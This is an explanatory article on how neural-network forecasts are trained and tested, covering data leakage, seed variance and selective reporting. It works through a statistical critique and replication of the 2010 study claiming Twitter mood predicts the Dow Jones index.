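# Small-sample neural-network forecasts that fail to reproduce, and how to tell a real signal from a lucky run

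## How a neural-network forecaster is trained, tested and compared

A neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through many adjustable settings, which its builders fit to past examples. A forecasting network uses known data, such as recent prices, to estimate something not yet known. Researchers have tried such networks on share prices, the locations of earthquake aftershocks, and world events. The evidence that a network works is nearly always a score on past cases, such as its *direction accuracy*, the share of forecasts that get the direction, up or down, right. But a network can score well without any foresight. One well-known study of Twitter moods and the Dow Jones index, for example, calculated its headline accuracy from fifteen trading days. To judge such a score, a reader needs to know how researchers fit the network, what they tested it on,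 and whether a second attempt would produce a similar score.

### From past values to a forecast

Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write a forecaster as a function:

ŷ(t+h) = g(X(t), θ)

X(t) is everything known up to time t, h is the number of steps ahead being forecast, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers. In a neural network, g is a chain of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Later units take the outputs of earlier ones as their inputs. In an ordinary network, training changes only the weights, not the layout of the chain.

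Suppose a shop has sales figures for twelve months, in thousands: 20, 22, 21, 23, 25, 24, 26, 27, 26, 28, 30, 29. The owner wants to forecast each month from the three before it. Every four consecutive months give one example, with the first three as inputs and the fourth as the target, so twelve months give nine examples.

| Row | Inputs | Target | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 22, 21 | 23 | training |
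| 2 | 22, 21, 23 | 25 | training |
| 3 | 21, 23, 25 | 24 | training |
| 4 | 23, 25, 24 | 26 | training |
| 5 | 25, 24, 26 | 27 | training |
| 6 | 24, 26, 27 | 26 | validation |
| 7 | 26, 27, 26 | 28 | validation |
| 8 | 27, 26, 28 | 30 | test |
| 9 | 26, 28, 30 | 29 | test |

Training starts from random weights. The computer runs the inputs of a training row through the network, compares the output with the target, and works out for each weight whether a small rise or a small fall would shrink the error. It adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and goes on to the next row, passing through the training set many times. One complete fitting, from random starting weights to final weights, is a *training run*. The starting weights are random because, as course notes from the University of Edinburgh explain, units that start identical receive identical corrections and stay identical,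 so the network can respond to only one weighted sum of its inputs.

The owner uses the validation set to make choices that training leaves open, such as how many units to use or when to stop. After all of that is fixed, the owner scores the network on rows 8 and 9. This is a *held-out test*, meaning a test on data that nobody used to fit the model or to choose among models. If the owner tries ten networks and keeps whichever does best on rows 8 and 9, those rows become more validation data and the shop has no held-out test left.

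Even a proper test score means little without a *baseline*, a simpler predictor scored on the same test. The obvious baseline here is the naive forecast, which predicts that next month will equal this month. It gives 28 when the true value was 30, and 30 when the true value was 29, so its average error is 1.5. A network with an average error of 1.6 is no improvement. On a random walk, a series in which each value is the last one plus fresh noise, the naive forecast is the best possible in theory, and Hewamalage and colleagues point out that any model that beats it there does so by chance. They count stock market data among the series that come close to random walks. They also distrust plots, because a naive forecast drawn over the real series looks very accurate. It is the same line shifted by one step, and viewers notice the small horizontal gap instead of the vertical gap, which is the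 forecast error.

### Fitting noise

With two units between input and output, the shop's network has eleven adjustable numbers (eight weights, plus an offset for each unit including the output) but only five training rows. With more adjustable numbers than rows, training can usually push the error on those rows close to zero whether or not sales follow any pattern. The weights then reproduce accidents of the training rows that will not recur, which is called *overfitting*.

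*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) is the standard demonstration that neural networks can fit random labels. The experimenters took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the labels with random ones, so the photographs no longer predicted the labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, with no change to the training settings. On new photographs their error was 90%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes.

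A perfect fit is not always a bad sign, because the same networks also fit the true labels closely and then do well on new photographs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses this puzzle at length. Training error is low in both cases, so only the test error can tell them apart. In the 1990s, Faraway and Chatfield found the same gap in forecasting when they fitted a variety of networks to a well-known series of airline data. A network with a good fit could still forecast poorly outside the fitted period.

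A neural network trained on few rows can easily fit noise, and if the test set is also small, the score is too coarse to reveal it. With two test months, for example, direction accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

### Why the split follows the calendar

Researchers usually shuffle photographs before dividing them into training and test sets. If they shuffle the shop's rows, row 5 may land in the test set and row 6 in the training set. The correct answer to row 5 is 27, which is also one of row 6's inputs, so training has used a number from the future, and a flexible network can exploit the overlap. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a common version of this mistake, in which researchers cut a series into overlapping windows before dividing it, so that some training windows reach into the test period.

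*Leakage* is the use, in training or preparation, of information the model would not have when making a real forecast. It can happen without shuffling. If the owner subtracts the twelve-month average from every figure before splitting the data, the later months influence the training rows. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers that documented errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 studies in total. Leakage occurred in all 17 fields.

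Leakage can also come through related series. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) compared two models on metro data from Madrid. One model's training data stopped where the test period began. The other's included related series that ran through the test period, but none of the test values themselves. The second model's average error was 248, compared with 439 for the first, a reduction of about 43% from leakage alone. Nearly all the training series moved with the target, which made the setting close to ideal for leakage, so the result shows what can happen rather than what is typical.

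The remedy is to train on earlier data and test on later data. Where one test period is too short, researchers can use a *rolling origin*, in which they fit the model on data up to some date, forecast the next step, move the date forward and repeat. Ordinary cross-validation, which cuts the data into several parts and tests on each in turn, ignores this time order. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) notes that all but one of its rounds train on data from after the test part.

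Shuffling does not inflate every score, though. Hewamalage and colleagues defend it for models that use only the series' own past values as inputs, provided the models fit well enough that their errors are uncorrelated. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that shuffled and time-ordered tests agreed on currency data. But a reader cannot tell from a score on shuffled data alone whether shuffling inflated it.

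### Where chance enters a score

Suppose the split is clean. The score still depends on things that have no bearing on whether the inputs are informative:

- Which cases fall in the training and test sets. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, retrained networks on five tasks, 200 times for each source of chance, and this one was the largest. Limited test sets explained much of it.
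- The starting weights. In the same experiments they generally produced less than half as much variance as the choice of cases.
- The order in which training rows come up. Programs commonly reshuffle the rows *within* the training set on each pass, which is harmless to the calendar but changes the final weights. Some networks also switch off units at random during training, a technique called dropout that Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, lists as another source.
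- The order of arithmetic on the hardware.
- The researcher's own choices of inputs, layers, stopping point and time window. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2022), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, count 41 design decisions that can lead to a false conclusion.

A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as starting weights and data order. A program draws the same starting weights every time it runs with seed 7, but different ones if the seed is changed to 8. *Seed variance* is how much a score changes when only the seed changes, say from 54% direction accuracy to 49%.

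Two training runs with the same seed can still give different results, because the seed does not fix the order in which the computer adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so that order can change the total, as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains. For example, if a computer kept three digits at each step, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right would give 100, because each 0.4 would be rounded away, but adding the two small numbers first would give 101. Graphics processors, the chips commonly used to train networks, split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order each time.

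Differences that small are negligible in a single operation, but training magnifies them. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the machine could represent, and the final models varied nearly as much as when every source of randomness was free to change. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, a 2026 paper on trading networks, repeated runs with the same seed covered 70% of the range of test returns that a hundred seeds produced. Researchers can often force a fixed order of arithmetic, though this slows the computation.

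The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases in the data, which is often far smaller than the number of rows. For example, thirty bank shares on the day of a crash are closer to one independent case than to thirty. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that when a model's errors are correlated, its measured accuracy varies more than the number of rows would lead one to expect.

This variation would be only a nuisance if people reported it. *Selection among results* means reporting the best of several models, inputs, time windows or seeds as if it had been the only one tried. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (Williams and Schuler, 2026) describes a hypothetical statistician whose drug trial shows no effect. Knowing that the method depends on the seed, the statistician sets a new one, reruns the analysis,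 gets a significant result and submits that analysis, in which nothing would look wrong.

### Three questions about a repeated result

"It reproduced" can answer any of three questions, and a yes to one is not a yes to the others.

In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019) define technical replicability as getting the same number again from the same code. This requires the code, the data, the seed and hardware that gives consistent results, and even the code and data are often missing. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies but dropped eight because they lacked the data or hardware. They reproduced 11 of the other 22 at least in part, counting a different number as a success if it led to the same conclusion. The success rate was 86% where the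 original researchers had shared code and data, and 33% where they had shared only data. Even an identical number is weak evidence of a real signal, because a program that leaks test data into training will reproduce its inflated score exactly.

Retraining a network with new seeds and testing it on new data both check whether it gives a similar score again. Fixing the seed cannot check this, because it only hides the spread. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares retraining with new seeds to measuring one object twice, to learn how precise the ruler is, before claiming that two objects differ in length. Many researchers skip this step. McDermott and colleagues found that about 38% of the papers they examined on machine learning for health, and about 17% of those on computer vision, described the variance around their results. In forecasting, *On Reporting Robust and Trustworthy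 Conclusions from Model Comparison Studies* (2023) ran time-series models many times, changing only the seed, and found that comparisons between such models easily lead to wrong conclusions. New data are the harder test, because a thousand seeds scored on the same fifteen days show only how steady the network is on those days.

Agreement between runs does not show that the inputs carry information about the future. If the market rose on 60% of the test days, a network that always predicts "up" will score 60% with every random seed. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes repeats that match the original's output, its analysis or only its interpretation, but each of these compares a repeat with the original, which may have been wrong.

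A comparison with a baseline exposes the problem in that example. Less obvious cases can be tested with a *control task*, which runs the same method on data from which the claimed signal has been removed. The shop's owner could randomly reassign the nine targets among the nine sets of inputs and train the network again. If the network scores as well on the scrambled rows as on the real ones, the order of past sales did not produce the score.

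A *reverse-direction baseline* tests a claim that one thing predicts another by using the same method to predict the supposed cause from the supposed effect. For example, someone who forecasts share prices from counts of web searches would also forecast the searches from the prices. If both forecasts seem equally successful, the result gives no reason to think that searches lead prices. Searches and prices may both follow the same news, or the method may appear to succeed even on unrelated data. They may also influence each other, so equal success weakens the claim but doesn't refute it.

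## Twitter mood and the Dow Jones: what thirteen correct days out of fifteen can show

Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010), in *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, tested whether the mood of Twitter users helps to forecast the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies. Their best network predicted the direction of the index correctly on 13 of 15 test days. Newspapers covered the result enthusiastically, and a hedge fund, Derwent Capital Markets, set out to trade on it. The fund closed in less than a year, according to *Shy of the Character Limit*, a long critique of the study by Lachanski and Pav (2017). Funds close for many reasons, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the forecasts worked. The study's own numbers are better evidence, and most of the analysis below uses only those numbers and school-level probability.

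### From tweets to a forecast

The researchers collected 9,853,498 tweets from about 2.7 million people, posted between 28 February and 19 December 2008. They kept those that seemed to describe the writer's mood, with phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me", and dropped any that contained a link. A program called OpinionFinder counted positive and negative words to give one mood score a day. Their own program, GPOMS, gave six more, which they named Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy. GPOMS used a list of 964 words, made up of the 72 in a psychological questionnaire and others that often occur near them on web pages.

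The researchers checked the mood series against two events that should affect the public mood. Calm dropped the day before the presidential election of 4 November, and Happy jumped on Thanksgiving. The series therefore probably pick up something about how people felt, but this check doesn't test whether share prices follow.

They tested that first with a linear model:

D(t) = α + β₁D(t−1) + … + βₙD(t−n) + γ₁X(t−1) + … + γₙX(t−n) + ε(t)

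D(t) is the change in the Dow on day t, X(t) is one of the mood series, ε(t) is noise, and the other Greek letters are numbers fitted to the data. If adding the γ terms improves the fit by more than would be expected by chance, economists say that X *Granger-causes* D. The name is misleading, because the result means only that past values of X carry information about D that past values of D do not. The test produces a *p-value*, the probability of an improvement at least that large if past mood added no information. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

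With seven mood series and lags of one to seven days, there were 49 tests. Calm had p-values of 0.013, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.036 at lags of two to five days, and no other series got below 0.05 at any lag. Useless mood series would produce about two and a half such p-values in 49 tests on average, so four is not many. It looks more impressive that all four belong to Calm, but tests at neighbouring lags reuse most of the same data, and one lucky match can show up several times. (The researchers may also have rescaled the mood series with data from later days, and Lachanski and Pav failed to replicate the effect.)

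The score of thirteen correct days out of fifteen comes from a *self-organising fuzzy neural network*, which Bollen and colleagues used because they argued that any link between mood and prices is almost certainly non-linear. "Self-organising" means that training changes the number of units as well as their weights, and "fuzzy" means that the units sort inputs into graded categories instead of yes-or-no ones. The network forecast each day's closing value from the closing values of the previous three days, with or without the mood scores for those days. They trained it on data up to 28 November 2008 and tested it on the fifteen trading days from 1 to 19 December.

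They did this for eight sets of inputs and kept the network's settings the same throughout, so the comparison between sets is fair. The average error in the table is the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average gap between the forecast and the true value, as a percentage of the true value. The day counts follow from the percentages.

| Inputs besides past prices | Days right, of 15 | Direction accuracy | Average error |
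|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 73.3% | 1.94% |
| OpinionFinder | 11 | 73.3% | 1.95% |
| Calm | 13 | 86.7% | 1.83% |
| Calm and Alert | 9 | 60.0% | 2.03% |
| Calm and Sure | 7 | 46.7% | 2.13% |
| Calm and Vital | 9 | 60.0% | 2.05% |
| Calm and Kind | 11 | 73.3% | 1.85% |
| Calm and Happy | 12 | 80.0% | 1.79% |

The abstract of the 2010 preprint gives the best accuracy as 87.6%, which is impossible with fifteen days, since thirteen correct is 86.7% and fourteen is 93.3%. Presumably someone swapped the 6 and the 7. The journal version, *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (Bollen, Mao and Zeng, 2011), corrects the abstract but still gives 87.6% in the paragraph on statistical significance. The error doesn't affect the argument, but Bloomberg repeated it in its report on the hedge fund.

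### Thirteen heads in fifteen tosses

If each forecast were a coin toss, there would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 equally likely sequences of right and wrong, and 105 of them would contain exactly thirteen correct forecasts. That is 0.32%, the figure Bollen and colleagues used. The usual calculation includes every result *at least* this good, so it adds the 15 sequences with fourteen correct forecasts and the one with fifteen. The total is 121 out of 32,768, or 0.37%, which is also the figure Lachanski and Pav give.

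This probability is small, and if someone had named one network and one test period in advance, the result would be decent evidence that the network was not just guessing. It is much weaker evidence about the network's accuracy. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies consistent with the result, runs from about 60% to 98%. One more wrong day would have lowered the score to 80%.

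But coin-tossing is the wrong comparison for a claim about *mood*.

### The same network without Twitter

The relevant baseline is in the first row of the table, where the same network got 11 of the 15 days right using past prices alone. Adding Calm raised the total by two days.

The Dow comes close to a random walk, so the price-only network's 11 correct days out of 15 may have been luck. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 11 right about 6% of the time. Prices may also have been slightly predictable that year, since Lachanski and Pav found that in 2008 the Dow's changes over the previous two days carried some information about the next one. The network with Calm used the same prices on the same days, so whatever helped the price-only network would have helped it too. Comparing the Calm network with a coin credits Twitter with that help.

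The natural way to compare two forecasters on the same days is a *paired test*. It ignores the days on which both were right or both were wrong, since those cannot separate them. On the remaining days, if mood adds nothing, each forecaster is equally likely to be the one that got it right. Bollen and colleagues do not report which days each network missed, but the totals leave only three possibilities:

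- The networks disagreed on two days, and the one with Calm won both. The chance of this is 1 in 4, so p = 0.25.
- They disagreed on four days, and Calm won three. The chance of at least three is 5 in 16, so p = 0.31.
- They disagreed on six days, and Calm won four. The chance of at least four is 22 in 64, so p = 0.34.

These p-values are one-sided, counting only results in Calm's favour, so they favour the claim most. Even the lowest is 0.25, far above 0.05. No score could have reached 0.05, because the baseline missed only four days. A network that got all fifteen right could have beaten it on just those four, and the probability of winning all four by luck is 1 in 16, or 0.0625. The test period was too short to show that mood improved the direction forecasts, however well mood worked.

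A forecaster with a true accuracy of 73%, the baseline's score, would get at least 13 of 15 days right 19% of the time.

The rest of the table supports the same conclusion. Of the seven sets that included mood, two beat the baseline, two tied with it and three did worse, and all three of the worse ones contained Calm. The seven averaged 10.3 days right, slightly below the network with no mood data. Bollen and colleagues explain the poor scores of two of these sets by suggesting that Sure and Vital contain no useful information, which lowers accuracy to chance. If so, adding a useless input to Calm cut the score by six days, from 13 to 7, and it is hard to see why a two-day gain should require a useful one.

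The average error, which measures the size of each miss, is also weak evidence for the claim. Adding Calm reduced it from 1.94% to 1.83%, and adding both Calm and Happy reduced it to 1.79%. The improvement of 0.11 percentage points from Calm adds up to 1.65 points over fifteen days. On 1 December, the first test day, the Dow closed at 8,149, so a forecast about 135 points closer on that day alone would account for the whole improvement. The index fell 680 points that day, so two networks' forecasts could easily have differed by 135. Bollen and colleagues also mark the 1.79% with the asterisk they use for significant results, but Lachanski and Pav point out that the paper presents no test behind it, and suspect that the asterisk just marks the lowest number in the row.

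Bollen and colleagues also took the 1.79% as confirmation that moods combine in a non-linear way, because adding Happy to Calm lowered the network's average error but added nothing in a linear model (p = 0.66). Lachanski and Pav object that the linear model predicted daily changes while the network predicted the level of the index, and that nobody scored the linear model on the test days. A simpler explanation is that Happy was uninformative. With Happy added, the network also got one fewer day right, and an uninformative input would produce about this mix of a small gain on one measure and a small loss on the other.

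### The best of seven

The abstract reports only the highest of the eight direction accuracies in the table. This is a mild form of selection among results, since Bollen and colleagues also printed the other seven.

Suppose the seven mood sets count as independent tries, each with a true accuracy of 73%, so that mood adds nothing. Each try then has a 19.4% chance of reaching 13 correct days and an 80.6% chance of falling short. The chance that all seven fall short is 0.806⁷, or 22%, so the best of the seven reaches 13 about 78% of the time. On this calculation, one should expect the headline score even if the mood data are useless.

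The 78% figure is too high because the tries were not independent. All seven networks used the same past prices on the same fifteen days, and six of them used Calm. They probably tended to miss together when the Dow did something that past prices gave no hint of. Networks that are right and wrong on the same days give fewer real chances of a lucky high score. If all seven had made identical forecasts, they would have amounted to a single try, with a 19% chance. The true chance is therefore between 19% and 78%. The forecasts were not identical, since one network scored 7 and another 13, but the totals alone are not enough to tell where in that range the chance falls.

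The 73% is an estimate from only fifteen days. If the true accuracy was 69%, the average of the seven mood sets, one try would get at least 13 days right about 10% of the time, and the best of seven independent tries would do so about 54% of the time. If the true accuracy was 50%, the best of seven would do so only 2.6% of the time, so picking the best input set would probably not produce this result if the network were just guessing. Selection is a plausible explanation because the network was already scoring well without mood.

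Bollen and colleagues could reasonably reply that the linear tests had already singled out Calm, on data that ended on 3 November, before the test period began. If Calm alone was their main candidate all along, there was only one try and no correction is due. The paper does not set it up quite that way. It presents the other combinations as open questions, since a mood that is useless alone might help alongside Calm. But even if Calm was the only candidate, the chance only goes back to 19%, and the paired p-value to 0.25 or more. They also report a single score for each input set and do not say how much it would change in another training run.

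### The authors' defence of the test period

Fifteen days in December were only one of many periods the researchers could have used, and they anticipated the objection that they had picked a lucky one. Their answer was a calculation. The whole data set, they wrote, contains about 10.9 periods as long as the test period. If each has a 0.32% chance of producing the score by luck, the chance that at least one does is

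1 − (1 − 0.0032)^10.9 = 0.034

or 3.4%. They concluded that neither chance nor a favourable choice of period was a likely explanation.

The paper is right to allow for other periods, but two of its inputs are wrong. The 0.32% should be 0.37%, to include the chance of getting fourteen or fifteen days right, which would have been at least as impressive. The 10.9 is the number of 20-day periods, but the test covered 15 trading days. Weekends had already been removed from the full data set, so it should have been divided by 15, giving about 14.5 periods. With both corrections, the chance of at least one such run by luck is about 5%, right at the usual significance threshold.

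The larger problem is that the formula still treats each forecast as a coin flip. A forecaster as good as the price-only network has a 19% chance of getting at least 13 days right in one period, and over the same 10.9 periods the chance of doing so at least once is 90%. The formula also allows for a choice of period but not for a choice of input set. If the researchers had been free to pick from 14.5 periods and seven input sets, all independent, coin flips would have produced at least 13 correct days in at least one combination about 31% of the time. There is no sign that they tried other periods, and early ones would have left too little data for training, so the 31% should not be taken as the real probability, but it does show how much their 3.4% depends on which choices they counted.

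Their second reason for choosing December was that the index had stabilised after months of turmoil and there were no "unusual or significant socio-cultural events". The evidence for this is mixed. The level of the index had settled, going by the monthly figures in StatMuse's *dow jones close by month 2008*. The gap between the Dow's high and low was about 900 points in December, compared with 2,200 in November and 3,000 in October. Lachanski and Pav also accept the description, because the test period lacked the extreme daily moves typical of the Dow over longer periods.

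However, PBS (2008) reported that the Dow fell 7.70% on 1 December. This was its fourth-largest loss in points up to then, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Official announcement of Recession precedes 680 point Dow decline* (2008). The same day, the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, declared that the country had been in one for a year (*Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008*, 2008). It is debatable whether the declaration counts as a "socio-cultural event", but it might have affected both mood and prices. Although prices had stopped falling month after month, daily changes in the Dow varied more over November and December together than in the period of the linear tests, with a standard deviation of 289 points against 200 in Lachanski and Pav's figures.

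Even if the period was as calm as Bollen and colleagues believed, that would be a poor reason for choosing it, because a real forecaster can't know on 30 November whether the next three weeks will be calm and has to forecast them either way. Lachanski and Pav add that a period without extreme moves makes the average error look better, since a wrong guess misses by less when the index moves less. They doubt that the result carries over to other periods.

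### What fifteen days can detect

None of this shows that Twitter mood is useless. A test this small would probably have missed a real effect of plausible size, and such tests overestimate the effects they do detect.

A network must predict at least 12 of the 15 days correctly to beat a coin at the 5% level, because a coin gets 11 or more right about 5.9% of the time. The test's *power* is the probability that a network with a given true accuracy reaches 12. The last column below shows the average score among the tests that reach 12.

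| True accuracy | Chance of 12 or more right | Average score when that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% | 82% |
| 55% | 4.2% | 82% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 82% |
| 70% | 30% | 84% |
| 80% | 65% | 86% |

Lachanski and Pav argue that a network that was right 60% of the time in all periods would be too profitable to believe. Yet even a network that accurate would pass the fifteen-day test only one time in eleven. Passing requires a score of at least 80%, and its passing scores would average 82%. When it passed, its edge over a coin toss would therefore appear to be 32 percentage points on average, when it was really 10.

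The last column hardly changes from top to bottom. A significant score from a fifteen-day test is somewhere in the eighties whether the forecaster is worthless or excellent, so we can tell very little from the 86.7% about which kind this one was. If journals and newspapers mostly pick up significant results, the small studies they cover will tend to report very high accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that this happened here. Lachanski and Pav compared the study with several dozen others that forecast markets from text, and it had the highest predictability. Pav also simulated an investor who could predict the Dow's direction with 86.7% accuracy all year. The investor's *Sharpe ratio*, a standard measure of return relative to risk, was above eight, far higher than that of any published strategy for timing the market. An accuracy nearer the bottom of the 60% to 98% interval, or below it, is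 much more plausible.

A longer test would have helped more than a better network. Researchers need roughly 150 trading days to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a forecaster that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing. If the forecaster is right 55% of the time, they need about 620 trading days, or two and a half years.

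## Repeating the Twitter study: undisclosed choices and the reverse-direction test

Fifteen test days were too few to show whether Twitter mood helps to forecast the Dow. Several groups tried to reproduce the result and failed, but they used tweets from later years. Traders who read the 2010 preprint might have removed the effect by trading on Twitter mood, in which case a failure on later data would be weak evidence against an effect in 2008. Lachanski and Pav avoided this problem by buying tweets from 2008.

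### Rebuilding the calmness series

Lachanski and Pav bought every surviving tweet from 2007 and 2008 that contained one of the original search phrases and no link. Users had since deleted some tweets, and the two estimated that they had 90% of the original data. Some early days had no usable tweets, so they began on 19 July 2007, the earliest date from which every day had at least one. They chose that date before analysing the longer series, and it left them with 10,670,826 tweets.

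They did not have GPOMS, the original mood program, so they had to build their own measure of Calm. The questionnaire behind GPOMS lists six words for a composed mood, such as "serene" and "relaxed", and six for an anxious one, such as "jittery" and "tense". Working from word lists of this kind, they scored each tweet as

(C − A) / (C + A)

where C and A are the numbers of composed and anxious words in it, and averaged the scores for each day. A tweet with two composed words and one anxious word scores 1/3. They also ran a ready-made sentiment program over the same tweets. The two series had a correlation of only 0.61, so even two reasonable measures of one mood, taken from the same tweets, can differ a good deal. For their main tests they used the word-count series because it looked more like the published graph of Calm.

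### The original window and a longer one

They then repeated the Granger tests, which check whether past mood improves a linear forecast of changes in the Dow. The table compares their p-values for Calm with the original ones.

| Days of past data | Original Calm | Rebuilt series, original window | Rebuilt series, extended window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.078 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.161 |
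| 3 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.126 |

In the original window, from 28 February to 3 November 2008, the rebuilt series shows a trace of the effect, with one p-value below 0.05 and the others not far above. But these p-values are favourable, because Lachanski and Pav tried three ways of handling weekends, when there are tweets but no share prices, and took the lowest p-value for each entry. The series from the ready-made program never produced a p-value below 0.05.

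In the fitted model, more calm one, three or five days earlier goes with a rise in the Dow, but more calm two or four days earlier goes with a fall. It is hard to see how mood could affect the market in this alternating way.

The extended window starts seven months earlier and ends on the same day. A real effect should usually become clearer with more data, but here the lowest p-value rose to 0.126. Lachanski had also tested November and December 2008 in an earlier paper and found no significant effect. The replicators suspect that the original start date was chosen because it gave low p-values. A more innocent explanation is that Twitter was small in 2007, and a handful of tweets measures public mood poorly. The p-values alone don't show which explanation is right.

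### Forty test days instead of fifteen

Lachanski and Pav tested on 40 held-out trading days, from 4 November to 31 December 2008, which include the original fifteen. They compared a linear model with *projection pursuit regression*. Like a neural network, this method applies curves to weighted sums of the inputs and adds up the results, but the fitting process also chooses the shape of each curve. It has few settings to tune, which reduces the chance of choosing one that works only by luck.

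| Model | Training data | Direction accuracy without mood | Direction accuracy with mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | extended window | 60.0% (24 days) | 62.5% (25 days) |
| Non-linear | extended window | 67.5% (27 days) | 57.5% (23 days) |
| Linear | original window | 60.0% (24 days) | 60.0% (24 days) |
| Non-linear | original window | 50.0% (20 days) | 55.0% (22 days) |

None of the differences between the last two columns is significant. The best of the eight scores, 67.5%, came from a model that used no tweets. Coin-flip guesses would score at least that well 1.9% of the time, but the best of eight independent sets of guesses would do so about 14% of the time.

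The difference in the second row is too small to show whether mood makes forecasts better or worse. The model with mood got four fewer days right, and in a paired test a gap of four days cannot give a one-sided p-value below 0.0625.

The *size* of the errors gives the original claim a little more support. Adding mood reduced the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss) in all four comparisons. For the models trained on the original window, the error fell from 273 points to 264 in the linear model and from 441 to 335 in the non-linear one. The non-linear models improved the most, but they had been very inaccurate without mood. Even with it, both did worse than a forecast of no change every day, which would have had an error of about 286 points, judging by the average and spread of the Dow's daily changes in this period.

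Forty days is still a short test. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 60% would do significantly better than chance, at the 5% level, only about a third of the time. But forty days is long enough to rule out the headline accuracy of 86.7% for the rebuilt series, because a model that accurate would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting 25 or fewer of the 40 days right.

The hedge fund's failure is also fair evidence against the claimed accuracy, if the fund used the published method. Lachanski and Pav report that Derwent Capital Markets hired Bollen and Mao as consultants and closed in early 2012. It tried to sell its mood data to traders and then auctioned its assets for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million. An investor with 86.7% accuracy would be right on about 218 of the 252 trading days in a year. Pav's simulation of that record gave a Sharpe ratio of more than eight,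 and Lachanski separately calculated that the ratio would stay above five after realistic trading costs. A fund with such a record would be very unlikely to close. The failure has little bearing, however, on whether mood gives a small edge.

### What the original study left open

Bollen and colleagues wrote that all their data and methods were available on a project website. Lachanski and Pav nevertheless describe the mood algorithm as proprietary, and from 2012 they asked repeatedly for help with the gaps without getting a meaningful reply. The main gaps are these:

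- **The mood algorithm.** The original paper gives the number of words in GPOMS but not the words or their weights. It also refers to a scoring table that the replicators could not find in the questionnaire. Bollen and Mao mentioned in a talk that the tool had gone through many versions. If they chose among versions by looking at the Dow, even without meaning to, the published p-values are too low. Nobody has shown that they did.
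- **The rescaling window.** The researchers rescaled each mood series using the *k* days before and after each date. They did not give k, or say whether the Granger tests used the rescaled series.
- **The tweets.** They used only 342,255 of their nearly ten million tweets for the Granger tests, with no explanation of how they selected them. Lachanski and Pav counted 787,715 tweets with mood content in the same months.
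- **The start date.** They had access to tweets from 2006 onwards and gave no reason for dropping everything before 28 February 2008.
- **The number of days.** A footnote gives the length of the Dow series as 64 days, but the stated window has 174 trading days. There are exactly 64 from 1 August to 30 October 2008, a shorter period for which the paper also reports a p-value, and a lower one (0.009 at three days). The footnote may be left over from an earlier draft, or the tests may have used fewer data than the paper suggests.
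- **The number of training runs.** The researchers listed the network's settings but not how many times they trained it. The thirteen correct days could come from the only training run, a typical one or the best of many.

Undisclosed choices that each look minor can combine into many possible analyses. Two mood measures, two start dates, three ways of handling weekends and five lengths of past data already give sixty. Lachanski and Pav estimated 1,155 models in this part of their work and disclosed that number.

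### A window that reaches into the future

The rescaling window can make an effect seem to come before its cause. Bollen and colleagues rescaled each day's mood by subtracting the average over a window from k days before to k days after, then dividing by the standard deviation over the same window. With k = 4, the rescaled mood for a given day depends on tweets from the next four days. Nobody could have calculated it on the day itself, so using it in a forecast is leakage. Zhichao Han, then a master's student at Manchester, pointed this out in 2012.

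Suppose mood only reacts to the market and never predicts it. It sits at 0 every day, until a big rise in the Dow lifts it to 9 for one day. The four days before the rise all have that day in their nine-day windows, so each has a window average of 1. Subtracting the average gives them a mood of −1. The rescaled data therefore show four days of low mood before the rise, even though mood didn't change until the rise happened.

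Lachanski and Pav worked out how strong this false signal is. Let Δ(t) be the change in the Dow on day t, scaled to have a variance of 1 and independent from day to day, and let mood react on the same day:

X(t) = βΔ(t) + ε(t)

Here β is the strength of the reaction and ε(t) is noise with variance σ². Now take a later day u that falls within the next k days. X(t) itself is unrelated to Δ(u). The window average is related to it, because one of its 2k + 1 terms is X(u), which contains βΔ(u). Subtracting the average therefore gives the centred mood a covariance of −β/(2k + 1) with the future change. The centred mood has a variance of (β² + σ²) × 2k/(2k + 1). Dividing the covariance by the square root of this variance gives the correlation, and since 2k/(2k + 1) is close to 1, the result is approximately

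−β/√(β² + σ²) × 1/(2k + 1)

For β = σ = 1 and k = 4, this is −0.707 × 0.111, or about −0.08. The formula leaves out the division by the standard deviation, but simulations of a million days that included it gave similar correlations.

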